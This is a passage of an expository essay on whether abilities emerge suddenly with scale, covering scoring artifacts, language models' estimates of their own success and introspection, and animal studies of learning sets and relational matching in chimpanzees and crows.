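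A pass mark can have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that grows smoothly with a model's scale s:

z = a log s + b.

If the test records only whether z is above a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at one scale. The same problem arises when a researcher counts a representation as present once a probe's accuracy passes 80%.

This argument shows that a jump in the score needn't reflect a jump inside the model, but it doesn't rule out real jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) says Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that some jumps could be real. It reports one in a small transformer, where several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

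*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the scoring explanation on two multiple-choice exams. Alongside accuracy, it used two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the right answer. On all three measures, performance improved markedly only after the model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level. This is good evidence of a turning point, where a flat curve starts to rise, that the scoring didn't create. But a turning point is a weaker finding than a sudden leap.

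Researchers also disagree about how large a leap must be to count as emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. One proposed measure of emergence divides the total gain, 85 points, by the median gain between neighbouring models, 10 points. The result, 8.5, falls below the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used, although the last step, from 20% to 90%, looks very much like a jump.

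Whether a network acquires an ability can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks that differed only in their random starting conditions. Their results formed separate clusters even on a continuous measure, so some runs acquired an ability and others of the same size didn't. Suppose the probability of acquiring it is 20% for a small network, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A researcher who trains one of each has a 64% chance of seeing the small network fail and the large one succeed, which looks like a clean threshold. In those cases, the threshold is as likely to appear between small and medium as between medium and large. The researcher would have to train networks of each size repeatedly to see that the probability of learning is what changes with size.

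None of these experiments measured whether a network represents what makes plans succeed. Their results are consistent with a sudden change in that representation, but they are not evidence of one.

### Predicting one's own success

A language model's estimate of whether it will succeed is closer to the property "achieves the goal". Evidence from models' internal activations mostly favours gradual growth with size. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on four models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The probes' advantage over guessing increased steadily with size. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise found the strongest and most consistent signal of correctness in the largest of their six models, but those models came from different families, so size wasn't the only difference.

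Models don't make equally good use of this information when asked for a prediction. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, the probes generally predicted success better than the models' own stated confidence did. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. More capable models generally weren't better at this. Only the Claude family showed a trend of improvement, and most Claude models still did worse than several of the others.

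Barkan and colleagues also offered models contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failed one. They chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success. A model that puts its chance of success at 80% expects to earn 60 cents per contract and should accept, but if its real chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average. These models could use an estimate of success, but their estimates were inaccurate.

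Other results on size are mixed. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. All the models showed some understanding of how much they knew, once they were large enough. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, found that models were generally poor at predicting properties of their own responses, such as whether they would find a question difficult, and that larger models weren't consistently better. "Self-knowledge" probably covers several abilities that don't necessarily improve together.

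Training may matter more than model size here. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activations of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their answers gave an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet in two of the models, linear probes detected the change with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. After fine-tuning on this kind of report, with no increase in size, a model correctly identified all 100 runs with alterations not used in training and all 100 unaltered runs.

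One of Ferrara's models always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident in that answer when its activations had been altered, which a test that recorded only the answer would have missed. The form of the question may also help to explain why *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that all its models with more than 1 billion parameters could introspect above chance. One of its tests asked models to compare the strengths of changes to their activations, and a model may do well at this even if it always answers "no" to "did anything change?" Accuracy on that test rose from about 85% to 95% as Gemma models got larger.

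Models can also learn to judge which problems they can solve. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models of several families and sizes to do this, and the skill carried over to the new settings they tested. So if a small model can't predict its own success, it's worth training it to do so before concluding that it is too small.

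### Monkeys, chimpanzees and crows

Psychologists had earlier faced the same question with animals. In 1949, Harry Harlow gave monkeys a series of problems in which one of two objects hid a reward. Each problem used a new pair of objects, so the first choice was always a guess. Medin (1972) reports that there were 344 problems. At first the monkeys improved gradually within each problem, but after hundreds of problems they could identify the rewarded object after a single trial.

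Harlow's monkeys came to follow a rule that works for any pair of objects: if the first choice is rewarded, stay with that object, and otherwise switch. They couldn't have memorized the answer to a new problem, so they had learned something general about what success depends on. But even a device that stores only its last choice and whether it was rewarded could follow this rule. The same monkeys improved with practice, so a researcher who had stopped after ten problems would have badly underestimated what they could learn.

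Relational matching is harder. The animal sees a sample pair and has to choose between two other pairs. If the sample is AA, the right choice is BB, and if the sample is CD, the right choice is EF. The correct pair never shares an item with the sample, so the animal has to match "same" with "same" or "different" with "different".

The first animals to match relations between relations were chimpanzees that had learned a system of symbols, and in 1983 the psychologist David Premack proposed that animals needed such a system to represent these relations. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, tested three chimpanzees that had no language training but had learned to associate tokens with "same" and "different". They matched the relations spontaneously and did as well as Sarah, a language-trained chimpanzee. Thompson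 and colleagues concluded that experience with the tokens, rather than language, explained the earlier successes. Christie and Gentner (2014) still saw a role for symbols, because chimpanzees passed only after symbolic training, though some needed as few as 32 trials. Rhesus macaques failed even after practice with same and different.

*Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, 2015) tested two hooded crows that had no such tokens. The crows had learned to choose a card that matched a sample in colour, shape or number of items. Each test session mixed 12 relational trials with 36 of the familiar kind, which now used pairs of items. The crows got food on every relational trial, whatever they chose, so they couldn't learn the answer from the rewards.

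In the first sessions with size, shape and colour, the crows chose the relational match in 56 of 72 trials (78%), where guessing would give 50%. On the familiar kind of trial, they were right 73% of the time. Smirnova and colleagues concluded that extensive experience with sameness is enough, and that an animal doesn't need a symbol for it. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson trained 29 baboons on relational matching and concluded that animals can perceive analogies without language, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*.

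Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, dispute what the crows had learned. They cite Jennifer Vonk's simpler explanation that the birds treated each card as a single pattern and noticed whether it had one colour or two. A crow could then match a one-colour card with another without comparing the items on either. They also worry that the crows heard or smelled the mealworms under the cards. Those cues might have helped in the earlier training, but they can't easily explain the relational trials, because both cups contained worms.

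If Vonk is right, the crows used a proxy and the test didn't require the relation. If Smirnova and colleagues are right, the relation doesn't require a symbol system. Either way, passing this test is no longer good evidence that an animal has a symbol system. Some harder relation might still require symbols. Dymond and Stewart point to relations that don't depend on how things look, as when a child hears that Mr. X is taller than Mr. Y and works out who is smaller.

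The crows' success also doesn't rule out a threshold for relational matching, since they had a great deal of relevant training and other species may need more or may never learn. A later review by Smirnova, Obozova and colleagues, *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, suggests that success may depend critically on the kind of matching an animal has practised. To separate the effects of species and practice, researchers would have to give different species comparable training, which Smirnova and colleagues had already called for in the crow study.
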